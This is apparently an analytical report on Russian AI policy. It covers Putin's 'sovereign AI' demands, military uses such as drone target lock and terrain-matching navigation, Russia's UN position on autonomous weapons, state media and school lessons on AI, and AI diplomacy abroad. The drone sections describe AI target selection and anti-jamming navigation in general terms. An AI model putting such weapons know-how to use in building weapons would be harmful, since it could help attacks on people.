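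His other remarks that day were less absolute. In TASS's *Putin calls for developing domestic competitive AI models*, he asks for a "maximal level of sovereignty", much like the Russian control of every stage he had demanded in November 2025. TASS's *Russia needs to develop its own LLMs to guarantee its progress* quotes him as saying that Russia can guarantee its defence only if it has its own language models. He then pointed out that developers in many countries share whole libraries of algorithms, and said Russia should use them effectively.

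www1.ru's *The Kremlin Discusses a Complete Transition to Sovereign AI* reported the opposite, that developers should train Russian models "without regard to foreign algorithm libraries". TASS quotes Putin directly, so its version is more reliable. It is also the more practical policy, because Russian engineers can read foreign code before they use it and still train the model themselves.

The instructions that followed were mostly civilian. Even the request to draw on the defence sector concerned money for AI in general. The presidential commission's tasks included risk assessment and AI for defence. Putin also told the heads of ministries to report publicly on their work with AI and to demonstrate working systems. According to www1.ru, they must do this every year. This could embarrass a ministry with nothing to show, but the defence ministry can hardly demonstrate its best work in public.

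### Recognition, lock-on and navigation

On 29 June 2026 Belousov told war correspondents that bringing AI into the military was one of his ministry's priority projects, RIA Novosti reported. Vesti quotes him as telling them that the forces use AI mainly to recognise images and lock on to targets automatically, and to navigate.

Target lock and image-based navigation both help a drone keep working despite jamming. A pilot who loses the video link just before impact will usually miss. If the drone has already locked on to a vehicle, its computer can keep the vehicle in the middle of the picture and steer towards it. When an enemy jams satellite navigation, the computer can compare the ground below with stored images to work out where the drone is. This is why Belousov said on a visit to troops in July that the main thing was to process data on board the drone, as Vesti reported.

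War produces a lot of data for training neural networks. Belousov said the ministry was installing a data-gathering system in every group of forces and sending the results to a central store so that manufacturers could train networks for their drones. This data may matter more than any one weapon, because manufacturers elsewhere have far less footage of real battles.

State outlets disagreed about which weapons he had meant in June. Zvezda, the defence ministry's channel, reported that he meant drones, while RT and Vesti reported air defence. He probably meant both. His July remarks confirm that the data store is for drones, but he also said that AI in air defence was one of seven projects the ministry had to finish in 2026. He said the ministry was working on it with at least one civilian company and that he expected a result by November. On 5 December, according to RIA Novosti, Putin told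 young scientists in St Petersburg that the armed forces were working very actively on AI for commanding troops and for finding new means of warfare, but he did not mention a finished system.

Belousov's description also weakens Putin's argument, which TASS reported in January 2026, that Russia needs its own language models to develop autonomous systems. To recognise a tank, a drone needs only a small image-recognition network that fits on a cheap computer. A language model could help a headquarters summarise reports or draft orders, so Putin has a better military case for using one in command than in drones.

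### What the wreckage shows

Outsiders can check claims about drones because drones crash on enemy territory and soldiers post videos of them. Official claims that command software speeds up decisions are much harder to test because the software stays on computers at headquarters.

The Lancet is a loitering munition, an explosive drone that circles while its operator looks for a target. In videos from late 2023, the operator's screen shows a message that the drone has locked on. That December the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, reported that Lancets recovered in Ukraine contained a Jetson TX2, a small Nvidia computer suited to image recognition. This is good evidence that the Lancet can follow a target a person has chosen. Its manufacturer, ZALA, has also advertised a newer version that finds targets itself and attacks in groups, but the public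 evidence for those abilities is much weaker.

A smaller attack drone, the V2U, may go further and choose its own targets. Ukraine's military intelligence service examined captured examples and reported in June 2025 that the drone uses AI to find and select targets without an operator. It found another Nvidia computer, a Jetson Orin, on a Chinese circuit board, and said the drone navigates by comparing camera images with stored pictures of the terrain. The parts are easy to verify, but target selection is harder to confirm because it depends on how the software behaves in flight. Ukraine also has an interest in making the drone sound formidable, since it wants tighter controls on chips. The V2U is still the best-documented case of such a Russian weapon.

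The Marker, a ground robot, is known mainly for boasts about what it could do. In early 2023 Dmitry Rogozin, a former deputy prime minister, said he was sending Markers to the Donbas and that they would automatically recognise and destroy American Abrams and German Leopard tanks, but nobody has published evidence that one did.

None of this hardware meets Putin's standard of "fully sovereign" products, and the software may not either. Global Voices, citing the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, reports that Russian developers build military programs on the foreign open models Mistral, Qwen, Llama and YOLO. It calls all four language models, but YOLO is a family of networks that find objects in images, which makes it the most directly useful for a drone. Joseph Redmon, the American who created YOLO, gave up this kind of research in 2020 partly because of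 its military uses. Borrowing these models makes sense for the army because it is quick and free.

### What Russia counts as human control

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons mainly in a group of experts that meets in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary bombs. In 2023 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for a binding treaty by 2026 to ban weapons that work without human control. Russia opposes such a treaty.

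In a June 2026 working paper for the UN, the Russian Federation (2026) argues that existing humanitarian law, which protects civilians and limits how armies fight, already covers weapons with AI. It says talks on restrictions would be "premature" because countries have not agreed on definitions, even of "AI". The Geneva group works by consensus, so Russia can reject any definition, and requiring agreed definitions first could postpone talks indefinitely.

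Russia does accept that people must keep control of military AI. But the paper leaves each state to decide how, and says that the control need not be direct. Acceptable methods include:

- making the system more reliable
- limiting its types of target, and the time, area and scale of its use
- being able to intervene and switch it off
- testing it in realistic conditions and training its operators
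- supervising its production and disposal

Some of these methods are real limits. A drone that can attack only armoured vehicles, within a small area and for twenty minutes, is less dangerous than one without these limits. But most of the methods apply before launch or after the weapon has left service, and the paper does not require a state to use all of them. A drone that chose its own victim could therefore count as being under human control if people supervised its production and disposal, which they can also do for a landmine.

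Russia has also used a narrow definition of autonomous weapons in Geneva, limiting them to fully autonomous unmanned machines, other than ordnance, that carry out missions without any operator involvement. The Lancet, a loitering munition, has an operator and is arguably ordnance, so it could fall outside the definition on both counts.

The paper is inconsistent about reliability. It rejects "reliability, explainability and traceability" as subjective ideas that have no place in the talks, but elsewhere it lists reliability as an advantage of military AI and as the first means of human control. The reason may be that an agreed standard would let others judge how reliable a state's AI is, while without one the state judges this itself. The paper takes the same line on legal reviews of new weapons, which states must carry out but need not share.

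Russian officials argue that military AI reduces the danger to civilians by making analysis faster and attacks more accurate. Konstantin Vorontsov, a foreign ministry official, was more balanced when he told the UN Disarmament Commission in April that new technologies could improve compliance with humanitarian law but also create additional risks. Accuracy protects civilians only if the attacker wants to spare them. In May 2025 a UN commission of inquiry found that Russian drone operators in the Kherson region had deliberately attacked civilians they could see on camera, and it classed these killings as crimes against humanity.

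### The votes, and two explanations for them

The working paper remarks that "a number of countries" distanced themselves from or voted against several UN documents on military AI. On the three General Assembly resolutions below, Russia was one of a very small number:

| Resolution | For | Against | Abstained | Voting against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons, December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | Russia, Belarus, India, Mali |
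| Autonomous weapons, December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | Russia, Belarus, North Korea |
| AI in the military domain, December 2024 | 159 | 2 | 5 | Russia, North Korea |

None of these resolutions bans anything. They asked for reports and consultations.

Anna Nadibaidze, a researcher on military AI, attributes Russia's position on autonomous weapons to its view of itself as a great power. *Great power identity in Russia's position on autonomous weapons systems* (2022) examines Russian statements in Geneva from 2014 to 2022. It finds that two ideas guided them: that the world should have several centres of power, and that other states must recognise Russia as an equal in running it.

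The 2026 paper fits her account well. It calls the international summits on "responsible" military AI "destructive" and says that a narrow circle of states wants to write standards there and impose them on everyone else. The grievance has some basis, since the organisers of the first summit, in The Hague in 2023, did not invite Russia. Russia also asks who would decide whether a state's use of AI is responsible, which is a fair question.

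Military interest is a simpler explanation. Russia is fighting a war in which jamming makes autonomous weapons valuable, and it has more to lose from a ban on them than most countries. This interest also explains why Russia prefers talks in Geneva, where the consensus rule gives it a veto.

Interest explains Russia's refusal to accept new rules better than a desire for recognition does. Russia takes part in the Geneva group as an equal, and a government that cared mainly about recognition could have made some concession there, but Russia has opposed restrictions in that group too. The votes in New York are harder to explain by interest. General Assembly resolutions on weapons do not bind states, so Russia could have abstained in 2023, as China did, without giving up any drones. The United States voted for all three resolutions in the table, then joined Russia in opposing another on autonomous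 weapons in late 2025, under a new president. American military needs had hardly changed in a year, so a government's attitude to the UN evidently affects its vote. Nadibaidze's evidence has a weakness too, because she relies on what diplomats said. A state that simply wanted no limits on its weapons would also talk about equality, since that argument wins more sympathy abroad.

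## How do state media and schools present AI?

Russian news outlets and the state's school lesson on AI mostly present it as a helper and rarely as a danger. Researchers have counted themes on news websites, in newspapers and on Telegram channels, but nobody seems to have published a content analysis of how TASS, RT or national television covers AI. There also seems to be no analysis of any coverage after 2024, which includes the whole period in which Putin has talked about "value sovereignty".

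### Three content analyses

In a content analysis, researchers sort a set of texts into categories and count them. *Technological discourse in the Russian media* (Puzanova, Tertyshnikova and Pavlova, 2024) sorted statements by speaker. *Mediatization of Artificial Intelligence Concept in the Russian Language Media Discourse* (Ilyinova and Kochetova, 2024) assigned each article a main topic. *Social construction of the media image of the phenomenon of "artificial intelligence"* (Goncharova, Lipatova and Napreenko, 2026) combined software analysis of Telegram posts with the researchers' own reading of them.

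| Study | Material | Benefit | Threat | Rivalry and national achievement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzanova and colleagues | 708 passages from RIA Novosti, Komsomolskaya Pravda and Lenta.ru, 2021–2022 | 91% positive | 9% negative | 29% of themes: national security and development |
| Ilyinova and Kochetova | 243 articles from six newspapers and websites, 2021–2023 | 44% on what AI does well | 9% on danger or misuse | Described but not counted |
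| Goncharova and colleagues | About 200 posts from four Telegram channels, 2024 | 8–47% of sentences, depending on the channel | 5–20% | 9 of 39 themes: AI in Russia; 14 of 39: politics and security |

None of the three measured rivalry or national achievement separately, so the last column holds only the nearest equivalents.

Puzanova and her colleagues searched the three sites by hand for "artificial intelligence", "neural network" and "algorithm", and kept passages that expressed an attitude to AI. Of 214 statements by politicians, civil servants and state companies, all but two were positive. State speakers described AI mainly as a tool for national security and development (38 per cent) or for medicine (33 per cent), and never as an ethical question. Of the experts' statements, 83 per cent were positive. The Orthodox Church was the only group that criticised AI more often than it praised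 it. Nine of its 16 statements were critical, and its representatives used words such as "devilish" and "soulless".

The 99 per cent figure for the state covers only statements that were positive or negative, because there was no neutral category. The line between state and business is also blurred, because the researchers counted state enterprises as part of the state but used an announcement by Sber, which the state controls, as an example of business. This hardly affects the result, since business was 98 per cent positive.

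Ilyinova and Kochetova compared three business outlets (Vedomosti, Kommersant and RBC) with three popular ones (Lenta.ru, Komsomolskaya Pravda and the weekly Argumenty i Fakty). The two groups were about equally favourable, with 45 per cent of business articles and 43 per cent of popular ones (46 of 107) rated favourable. The published table gives the popular share as 49.5 per cent, which doesn't match its own counts. The groups differed on danger, which was the main topic of ten popular articles and no business ones. The business outlets also ran seven articles on regulation, while the popular ones ran none.

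In Ilyinova and Kochetova's study, journalists and the officials they quoted often argued that AI was inevitable, that Russia needed it and that countries were competing for it. Lenta.ru, for example, asked why AI gives Russia a chance to win in global competition. The researchers did not count how often such arguments occurred.

The Telegram study found opposite balances of positive and negative coverage with two different methods. Software that scored the tone of RIA Novosti's posts rated 7.5 per cent negative and 3.6 per cent positive. When the researchers read the posts and judged how each sentence made AI look, 41 per cent were favourable and 20 per cent unfavourable. The software looks for emotional words, so it scores a dry report that AI can predict diabetes 13 years ahead as neutral, even though the report makes AI look very good. The researchers' reading is therefore the better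 guide to the impression a subscriber would get.

On that measure, RIA Novosti had a larger unfavourable share than the other three channels, which do not belong to official news agencies. Its themes were also the most political, with nine of ten concerning government or international relations, and its most common words included "BRICS" and "Putin". Goncharova and colleagues counted 12 mentions of ChatGPT on its channel, while Russia's GigaChat was not among its frequent terms, so the agency was evidently not just advertising Russian products.

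Ownership complicates these findings because Lenta.ru, which appears in two of the studies, belonged to a company that sells AI. Sber took control of its parent company, Rambler, in 2020. But Russian journalists who rewrite press releases would produce favourable coverage even without state control. J. Scott Brennen and colleagues found in 2018 that nearly 60 per cent of British news articles about AI were tied to companies' products and announcements.

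### One speech in the state and private press

The best available evidence for 2026 is how different outlets reported Putin's AI Journey speech of 26 November. One evening's headlines are a small sample, but every editor had the same speech to choose from. The Moscow city government owns Argumenty i Fakty, so the table counts it as a state outlet.

| Outlet | Control | What the headlines emphasised |
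|---|---|---|
| RIA Novosti | State | One remark per item, including the "value code" |
| RT, in Russian | State-funded | Russia must control the safety of its own models |
| Vesti | State | The threat of foreign values "imposed" through neural networks |
| Argumenty i Fakty | Moscow city | A model trained on foreign values suggests them to people |
| Sputnik International | State, for foreigners | Russia wants AI to spread more widely |
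| Kommersant | Private | Models should learn domestic values |
| RBC | Private | Putin revised his "ruler of the world" remark |
| Vedomosti | Private | Strategy, sovereign models and bans |

State outlets emphasized different messages from the speech. RIA Novosti published at least six one-quotation items in half an hour, on subjects ranging from AI's new level of autonomy to its wider use in Russia and its role in personal development. A reader who saw only one of these would have had a very different idea of the speech depending on which one it was. RT ran a second item, on Russia's continued bet on sovereign models.

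Vesti made Putin's warning about values harsher. He said that a model "imperceptibly suggests" values to its users, which could happen without anyone intending it. Vesti's headline used the word *navyazyvanie*, "imposition", which implies intent.

Privately owned outlets also put the theme of values in their headlines. Kommersant led an item with it, and RBC published a separate report on it at 19:03. Vedomosti was the exception. Its news feed that evening included eight headlines about the speech, and none mentioned values. They covered subjects such as data centres, a choice of AI apps on smartphones, teachers and Russia's limited population. Business readers could use most of this information, but companies could not yet act on the warning about values.

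RBC's headline was the only one in the table that compared the speech with what Putin had said before. Life.ru gave some context for Putin's call to avoid excessive bans by citing Prime Minister Mishustin's October remarks on regulation, but it did not ask whether the two were consistent.

Putin's doubts about whether advanced models would make money also got little attention. None of the state headlines in the table mentioned them, and Sputnik International mentioned them far down in its English text. Vedomosti ran a headline on a related remark by the conference's host, German Gref, who said the AI bubble was deflating smoothly and posed no risk of a financial crisis.

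### News about America when the economy is bad

Choosing what to cover can influence readers even if every report is accurate. *Framing and Agenda-setting in Russian News* (Field, Kliger and colleagues, 2018), the best-known study of this in a Russian newspaper, predates the AI boom. It analysed 118,532 articles that Izvestia published between 2003 and 2016. The researchers chose Izvestia because it was widely read and, in their view, strongly influenced by the government.

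The share of articles that mentioned the United States at least twice was high in years when Russian GDP was low, with a correlation of −0.83 (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). The exception was 2008, when Russian GDP peaked but the United States had both a financial crisis and a presidential election.

A fall in the Russian stock market helped to predict more mentions of the United States in the following month, but more mentions did not predict a fall in the market. After a 10 per cent fall, mentions rose by only roughly 3 to 4 per cent. After bad months for the market, articles about America also contained more words to do with terrorism, bombs and hostile countries. The researchers read a sample and found that articles repeatedly portrayed American forces as immoral, dwelt on threats to the United States, and belittled its weapons in comparison with Russia's.

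Field and colleagues call this a strategy of distraction. They have good evidence for the timing but weaker evidence that the distraction was intended. Some events, most obviously the sanctions that followed the annexation of Crimea in 2014, damage the Russian market and are also news about the United States, so an editor who simply reported them would produce part of the same pattern.

AI suits the kind of selection the study describes. An editor who wants to draw attention away from prices at home can run a story about American lay-offs, an American stock-market bubble or a dangerous American chatbot, and the story may be true. But the study's data come from one newspaper and end six years before ChatGPT appeared, so they cannot show that any outlet now uses AI in this way. The study also did not measure what readers believed. Someone could repeat the test by comparing the monthly number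 of stories about American AI with the Russian stock market, but nobody seems to have done so.

### Eleven days from speech to classroom

Schools have followed Putin's words on AI more directly than newspapers have. Since September 2022, Russian schools have started the week with a lesson called "Important Conversations", scripted by the education ministry. Putin spoke about AI at the Valdai Club on 7 November 2024, and on 18 November pupils in grades 8 to 11, aged about 14 to 17, had a lesson on the subject.

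According to Meduza's *Russian authorities rush out new 'patriotic' lesson for high schoolers*, which relied on the exiled investigative outlet Agentstvo, the ministry changed the curriculum at the last minute because of the president's speech. It was the first time a presidential speech had led the government to update these materials mid-term. Meduza reported that pupils would study quotations, including that AI "is impossible to ban" and that Russia must develop sovereign AI "based on national algorithms and laws".

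The lesson script paraphrases both statements for the teacher to read out. At Valdai, Putin himself said he hoped that use of the internet would be based on "sovereign algorithms", and suggested that Russia could prove itself a technological leader by exporting AI to partner countries. The Valdai passage comes near the end of the script, and much of the rest is general material on AI, which helps explain how the ministry could prepare the lesson in eleven days.

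Sber, a bank that sells AI to the state, was the official "partner" of the lesson. Pupils watched an interview with the head of one of its AI teams, and teachers who expected difficulties could show a ready-made "Lesson from Sber" instead. The script also directed pupils to online talks from AI Journey the following month.

The lesson was to last 30 minutes and to develop two values, patriotism and high moral ideals. It went roughly as follows:

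1. Pupils discussed where they met AI and whether it could think or invent.
2. The teacher explained its advantages, such as speed, accuracy and freedom from tiredness.
3. The teacher described Russian achievements.
4. The class debated the risks.
5. The teacher passed on Putin's remarks and asked why Russia had to lead in AI "right now".
6. Pupils considered future projects and whether they wanted to work in the field.

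In the third step, pupils were told that Russia "holds leading positions" in technology, especially AI. The evidence was prizes in programming contests, service robots from the company Promobot, a system that diagnoses heart disease, Yandex's driverless cars, and two examples from Sber's own business. These are real achievements, but they do not amount to world leadership. Part of the driverless-car team had left Yandex a few months earlier with Yandex's former Dutch parent company.

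The script includes good questions about AI's risks and gives teachers reassuring answers. Teachers are to tell pupils who worry about jobs that AI will mainly take over hard or dangerous work and that new professions always replace old ones. If pupils ask whether AI could escape human control, teachers are to explain that a neural network only calculates and cannot make friends, love or sympathise. That does not answer the question, because a system could be hard to control without having feelings. The suggested reading includes Arthur C. Clarke's *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in which a spaceship's computer kills most of the crew.

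The script also tells teachers that specialists think AI cannot come up with anything fundamentally new. Original mathematical proofs by AI have since shown this to be wrong. The script gives teachers questions about fraud, leaks of personal data and the manipulation of public opinion, but no model answers. However, pupils heard plainly that Russia had no legislation regulating AI and that everything depended on the morals of the developers, many of whom had signed an ethics code.

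The last part compares the brain's energy use with AI's. According to the script, AI uses 500,000 kilowatt-hours a day to answer 200 million requests, while a brain needs about as much power as an energy-saving bulb. But this compares one brain with a service for millions of people. By the script's figures, each request uses 2.5 watt-hours, which a brain running on about 20 watts uses in seven or eight minutes.

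The lesson moved from this comparison to the Kurchatov Institute, which is working on "nature-like" computers that use less energy. Teachers could show a video in which its head, Mikhail Kovalchuk, a close associate of Putin, says that "all war in the world, so to speak, is only over resources", according to Meduza. The teacher closed by expressing confidence in a future built on technological achievements and "worldview sovereignty", a phrase Putin was using at the time.

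The script is good evidence of what officials wanted teenagers to hear, but much weaker evidence of what happened in classrooms, because teachers could adapt it and most of the lesson was discussion. The script's tone is close to that of the news coverage. Goncharova and her colleagues quote a RIA Novosti post about new school textbooks, which the publisher said would explain why AI is "not a threat but a helper".

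### AI in state newsrooms

State media also use AI to produce content. RIA Novosti's report on the "value code" opens with a summary labelled as the work of "RIA AI", but the label does not name the model that produced it. Only one of the summary's three sentences is about what Putin said, and the other two describe the conference. The article is so short that the summary saves readers almost no time.

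In 2025 the defence ministry's television channel, Zvezda, began a weekly satirical programme that it advertised as AI-generated, the technology site 404 Media reported. The programme featured synthetic versions of Donald Trump and Emmanuel Macron. This format lets a state channel invent statements by foreign leaders and present them as satire.

In the most serious allegation, the American justice department said in July 2024 that a deputy editor-in-chief at RT had organised the development of software that used AI to create fictitious social media users. The department identified 968 such accounts on X, some of which posed as Americans and spread pro-Russian messages. No court has tested the claim. If it is true, RT's staff used AI to try to influence foreigners, which is roughly what Putin fears foreign models will do to Russians.

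Life.ru, which the digital ministry helps to fund, illustrated Putin's appeal to develop AI in Russia's interests with a picture made in ChatGPT. OpenAI does not serve Russia, so the editors probably used a workaround or an intermediary. Sber and Yandex both have image generators that work there, but the editors may have preferred ChatGPT's pictures. Russian developers face the same problem with many other customers, who choose the product they like best even though they can read every day that domestic AI is a patriotic cause.

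## What does Russia say about AI to other countries?

Russian officials tell other governments much the same thing they tell Russians, that relying on foreign AI is dangerous and that a country should have models it controls. Abroad, however, Russia is the foreign supplier, and its officials want countries in Asia, Africa and Latin America to depend less on American companies by working with Russian ones. They have launched an alliance and proposed a summit, but nobody has publicly identified a government that uses a Russian model.

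### Equality and colonialism

In a December 2024 speech published on the President of Russia site, Putin promised the countries of the Global South and East "consultative and technical assistance" with AI. He spoke of joint projects with equal access to knowledge and technology, and offered to help build generative models in other languages. This was more practical than his 2017 promise to share AI as Russia shares nuclear technology. In May 2026 he told the Eurasian Economic Forum in Astana, Kazakhstan, that countries and transnational corporations were already competing for primacy in AI, according to RT's *Putin announces international AI alliance* (2026). He said Russia was one of the few countries that could develop their own systems and pay for large projects.

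Russia makes the charge of colonialism mostly in its wider diplomacy. In February 2024 United Russia, the ruling party, hosted delegates from dozens of countries at a Moscow forum against "modern practices of neocolonialism". Igor Ashmanov, the member of the presidential human rights council who wanted chatbots to give children one answer, has warned for years of "digital colonisation". When Putin offers AI to foreigners, he tends to use softer words such as equality and respect.

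The comparison to colonialism came from outside Russia. In *The Costs of Connection* (2019), the media scholars Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias called technology companies' collection of personal data a new colonialism. In 2023, Time magazine reported that a contractor for OpenAI had paid Kenyans less than two dollars an hour to label violent and abusive text. African governments therefore have their own reasons to listen to Russia, though a grievance against American companies is not evidence that Russian companies would treat them better.

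Officials are less polite about the same countries when they talk to specialists at home. In one presentation, SAPFIR, the economy ministry's project office for AI research, puts South-East Asia, Africa and South America in a group of "consumer countries" that have no AI of their own and follow a leader. This is inaccurate for some of them, including Singapore, which has built its own models. SAPFIR also says that Russia wants to stop being an observer, deal with others as an equal and eventually become a leader itself. Its partners would then be following Russia. SAPFIR adds that Russia hopes international cooperation will make up for its problems at home.

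Some of Russia's message about AI reaches foreign readers as advertising. In November 2025 the Qatari newspaper The Peninsula published *AI-based solutions are crucial to state, technological, and value sovereignty of country*, a report on Putin's appearance at the AI Journey conference, with the label "Sponsored Article".

### An alliance run from Moscow

The AI Alliance Network began at AI Journey on 11 December 2024, where Putin watched the signing. Its members are national associations of AI companies and researchers, not governments. According to TASS's *Russia’s Alliance for Artificial Intelligence joins international AI-alliance*, 18 associations joined from 15 countries: Azerbaijan, Belarus, Brazil, Chile, China, Cuba, Ethiopia, India, Indonesia, Iran, Morocco, Russia, Serbia, South Africa and Tunisia.

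Egypt and the United Arab Emirates, which had joined the BRICS group of large developing economies that year, are missing from the list, as is Kazakhstan. The Emirates matter more than Egypt because they have spent heavily on AI and could have paid for joint projects.

According to Dawn (2024), Sber said the network would support joint research and work on regulation, and help members sell products in one another's markets. Sber hosted the first meeting at its headquarters. Members agreed that Russia's own AI Alliance would run the secretariat and elected one of the Alliance's staff, Andrey Neznamov, as secretary general, according to Capital Ethiopia's *Sber hosts first meeting of International AI Alliance* (2024). Deputy Prime Minister Chernyshenko told them Russia wanted AI agents that would "spread our common values". A UN adviser on AI also spoke, which gave the event some international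 standing.

The clearest result so far is the "foresight" exercise that Putin promised at the launch. Skoltech, a university in Moscow, hosted one session, with working groups on mathematics, on generative models, and on governance and multi-agent systems (Skoltech 2025). According to SAPFIR, there were 21 sessions and 32 interviews in all, and researchers from India, China, Vietnam, France and Peru work in Russia's AI centres. The scientific cooperation is real, but its main product was a research agenda that Russia now uses for its own centres. There seem to be no reports of a joint model or a sale that the alliance arranged.

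In Astana, Putin said that Russia had helped to establish an AI alliance of scientific, academic and business communities. RT presented this as a new initiative, and Pakistan's Samaa TV also reported it in *Putin sees AI as key battleground for global economic leadership*, but neither outlet named any members. Putin probably meant the 2024 network, which fits his description. His proposal for a high-level meeting on AI in Russia in 2027 was new. Participants would discuss sovereign models, linked computing and energy infrastructure, and ways to adapt AI to local needs.

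The forum produced one document at government level. The leaders of the Eurasian Economic Union (Armenia, Belarus, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Russia) signed a joint statement on the responsible development of AI, according to TV BRICS's *EAEU countries adopt joint statement on responsible development of AI* (2026).

China is building organisations that rival Russia's for the same countries. In July 2025 a conference in Shanghai launched a BRICS network for the AI industry and an international industry alliance, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Key alliances launched to boost China-BRICS AI cooperation* (2025). China's government also proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation that month. A Brazilian or Ethiopian association can join both Russia's and China's organisations, but China has far more chips, money and models to share than Russia.

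### Who would control an exported model?

The July 2026 law makes promoting Russian models abroad part of the country's international AI policy. A month before Putin signed it, Sber's Alexander Vedyakhin told Reuters that the bank's intended customers were African, Asian, Latin American and Pacific states that want their own AI but lack the money to develop it. He admitted that the first systems might be slower and less advanced than the best foreign ones, but said they would be cheaper and that customers could adapt them.

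*Russia wants to sell ‘sovereign AI’ abroad. Here’s what it’s really selling*, from the American think tank the Atlantic Council, examines what a foreign customer would own. The law does not settle this, and the answer depends on the form of the sale. A government that downloads GigaChat 4 and runs it on its own servers is as safe from Moscow as a Russian company running a Chinese model is from Beijing. If Sber adapts and maintains the model, the customer depends on Sber for updates and repairs. If the model runs in a Russian data centre, Russia has the button that Putin warns his own citizens about, and legal powers to obtain the customer's data.

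Russia's official "sovereign" and "national" labels do not help foreign buyers. Models with these labels must run in Russia, so a copy running in Addis Ababa would presumably not qualify. Putin tells foreigners that AI should reflect each civilisation's traditions, but the models his government approves will be those that officials have checked against Russian traditions.

Some governments may want Russian AI more for its censorship controls than for the model itself. In April 2026 Alexander Shoitov, a deputy digital minister, said that AI should have mechanisms to censor both questions and answers. An authoritarian government could ask Sber to replace the Russian list of forbidden subjects with its own. This would increase the government's sovereignty, but hardly that of its citizens. Chinese companies have at least as much experience with such filters, so Russia has competition here too.

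### The United Nations and the summits

Russia has cooperated far more at the UN on civilian AI than on military AI, where it has often voted almost alone. It has mostly let resolutions pass while objecting to anything resembling international supervision.

| Date | Occasion | Russia's position |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | First Security Council meeting on AI | Questioned whether the Council should discuss it |
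| March 2024 | American-drafted resolution on safe and trustworthy AI | Let it pass without a vote |
| July 2024 | Chinese-drafted resolution on helping poorer countries build AI skills | Let it pass without a vote |
| September 2024 | Pact for the Future, with a digital compact attached | Tried to add a clause against UN interference in domestic affairs; lost by 143 votes to 7 |
| August 2025 | Resolution creating a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI | Let it pass without a vote |
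| February 2026 | Appointment of the panel's members | Voted in favour |

In July 2025 Russia also joined a BRICS statement that called for the UN to be at the centre of AI governance. One of SAPFIR's slides appears to list the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue as bodies under American influence, next to an American-led initiative on chip supplies. If that is the ministry's view, it is mistaken or out of date. The United States and Paraguay were the only countries to vote against the panel's members in February 2026, and American officials had already rejected any UN role in governing AI. The ministry is nevertheless preparing its research centres to take part in the Dialogue, perhaps because it would rather join a body it distrusts than be left out.

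Russia had no part in the declarations of the first three AI summits, at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, Seoul in 2024 and Paris in 2025. China attended Bletchley despite its rivalry with the West, but Russia was also fighting a war in Europe. The New Delhi summit of February 2026 was more open to Russia. SAPFIR reports that it supported Russian AI centres there and nominated scientists for an Indian network of research institutions. A summit in Russia in 2027 would let Putin choose the guests and the agenda.

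At the Valdai Club in October 2026, he said that the world must work out rules for AI in good time, RIA Novosti reported. This is hard to reconcile with Russia's dislike of supervision unless the rules leave each state to supervise itself. Asmolov (2026), in *The rise of AI sovereignty*, argues that authoritarian states can influence global AI governance through the idea of sovereignty alone. He connects this with "reflexive control", a Soviet theory about getting opponents to make the choice you want by shaping how they see the situation. The popularity of AI sovereignty is weak evidence of Russian influence, because France and India want their own AI for commercial and strategic reasons that would exist without Russia.

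### Kazakhstan has more than one partner

Kazakhstan should be among the easiest countries for Russia to win over. It shares a long border with Russia, belongs to the same economic union, and most of its people know Russian. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev joined Putin at AI Journey on 26 November 2026 and advised the Kazakh delegates to work "hand in hand" with their Russian friends, Vesti reported. *Президент Казахстана выступил на конференции AI Journey 2026 в Москве* (Mamrov, 2026) quotes him on Russia's "evident successes" in AI under the hardest geopolitical conditions.

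Tokayev also told Putin that Sber and Yandex were welcome in Kazakhstan, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Kazakhstan boosts AI co-operation with Russia* (2026). He called Yandex the country's biggest employer, probably counting taxi drivers and couriers who find work through its apps. Yandex's success there shows that a Russian technology company can do well abroad, but that success is in taxis and deliveries rather than in providing a language model for the state.

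He had been just as warm elsewhere. In July he praised China's "remarkable achievements" in AI at a conference in Shanghai, according to *The Head of State addressed the World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026), published by his office, Akorda. In October he received Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, in Astana. During the visit, Freedom Holding, a Kazakh financial group, announced a $2 billion "Sovereign AI Hub" and an order for up to 300 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips. So in Kazakhstan, "sovereign AI" can mean American hardware that a local company owns.

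Kazakhstan's own language model has a similar origin. Researchers at Nazarbayev University in Astana released KazLLM in December 2024, built on Meta's open-weight Llama. Kazakhstan has since launched two supercomputers and begun a "data center valley", according to 24.kz's *AI and digital economy take center stage at EAEU forum in Astana*. It also passed a law on AI eight months before Russia did. Kazakhstan therefore does not fit well in SAPFIR's third group, the passive consumers.

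Russia may need Kazakhstan's computing more than Kazakhstan needs Russia's models. Freedom's order comes to 2,400 chips if each server holds the usual eight. B300s are more than twice as fast as the chips DeepSeek used for V3, so a cluster of that size could train a model like GigaChat 4 in little more than a month. A new Russian decree lets companies use data centres abroad if the security services agree. AsiaOne reports that Putin signed it after Ukrainian drones targeted data centres in Russia. Kommersant's sources say German Gref, who was born in Kazakhstan, often visits Astana. His talks in China in May about buying the best Chinese chips were inconclusive.

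None of this shows that Sber will train models in Kazakhstan. Neither Sber nor Yandex has said whether it will move anything abroad, and Freedom has a great deal to lose by helping. Its shares trade in New York, and the United States put Sber under blocking sanctions in 2022. Freedom's founder, Timur Turlov, gave up his Russian citizenship and cut his business ties with Russia that year. Tokayev could also lose access to Nvidia's chips if they ended up serving Russian customers. He can welcome Russian companies with little risk as long as he keeps them away from those chips.

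Kazakhstan also has a political reason for caution. In June 2022 Tokayev said on stage beside Putin in St Petersburg that his country would not recognise the separatist "quasi-states" in the Donbas. A Russian chatbot in Kazakh schools might teach children that these are legitimate states. Tokayev was at AI Journey when Putin warned about foreign values, and that warning was also a good argument against Kazakhstan adopting GigaChat.

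Russia has a stronger offer in energy. In 2025 Kazakhstan chose Rosatom to lead construction of its first nuclear power plant, and data centres will need the electricity. But Tokayev's government spread its risk by naming a Chinese company to lead the next one.

### The price of a free model

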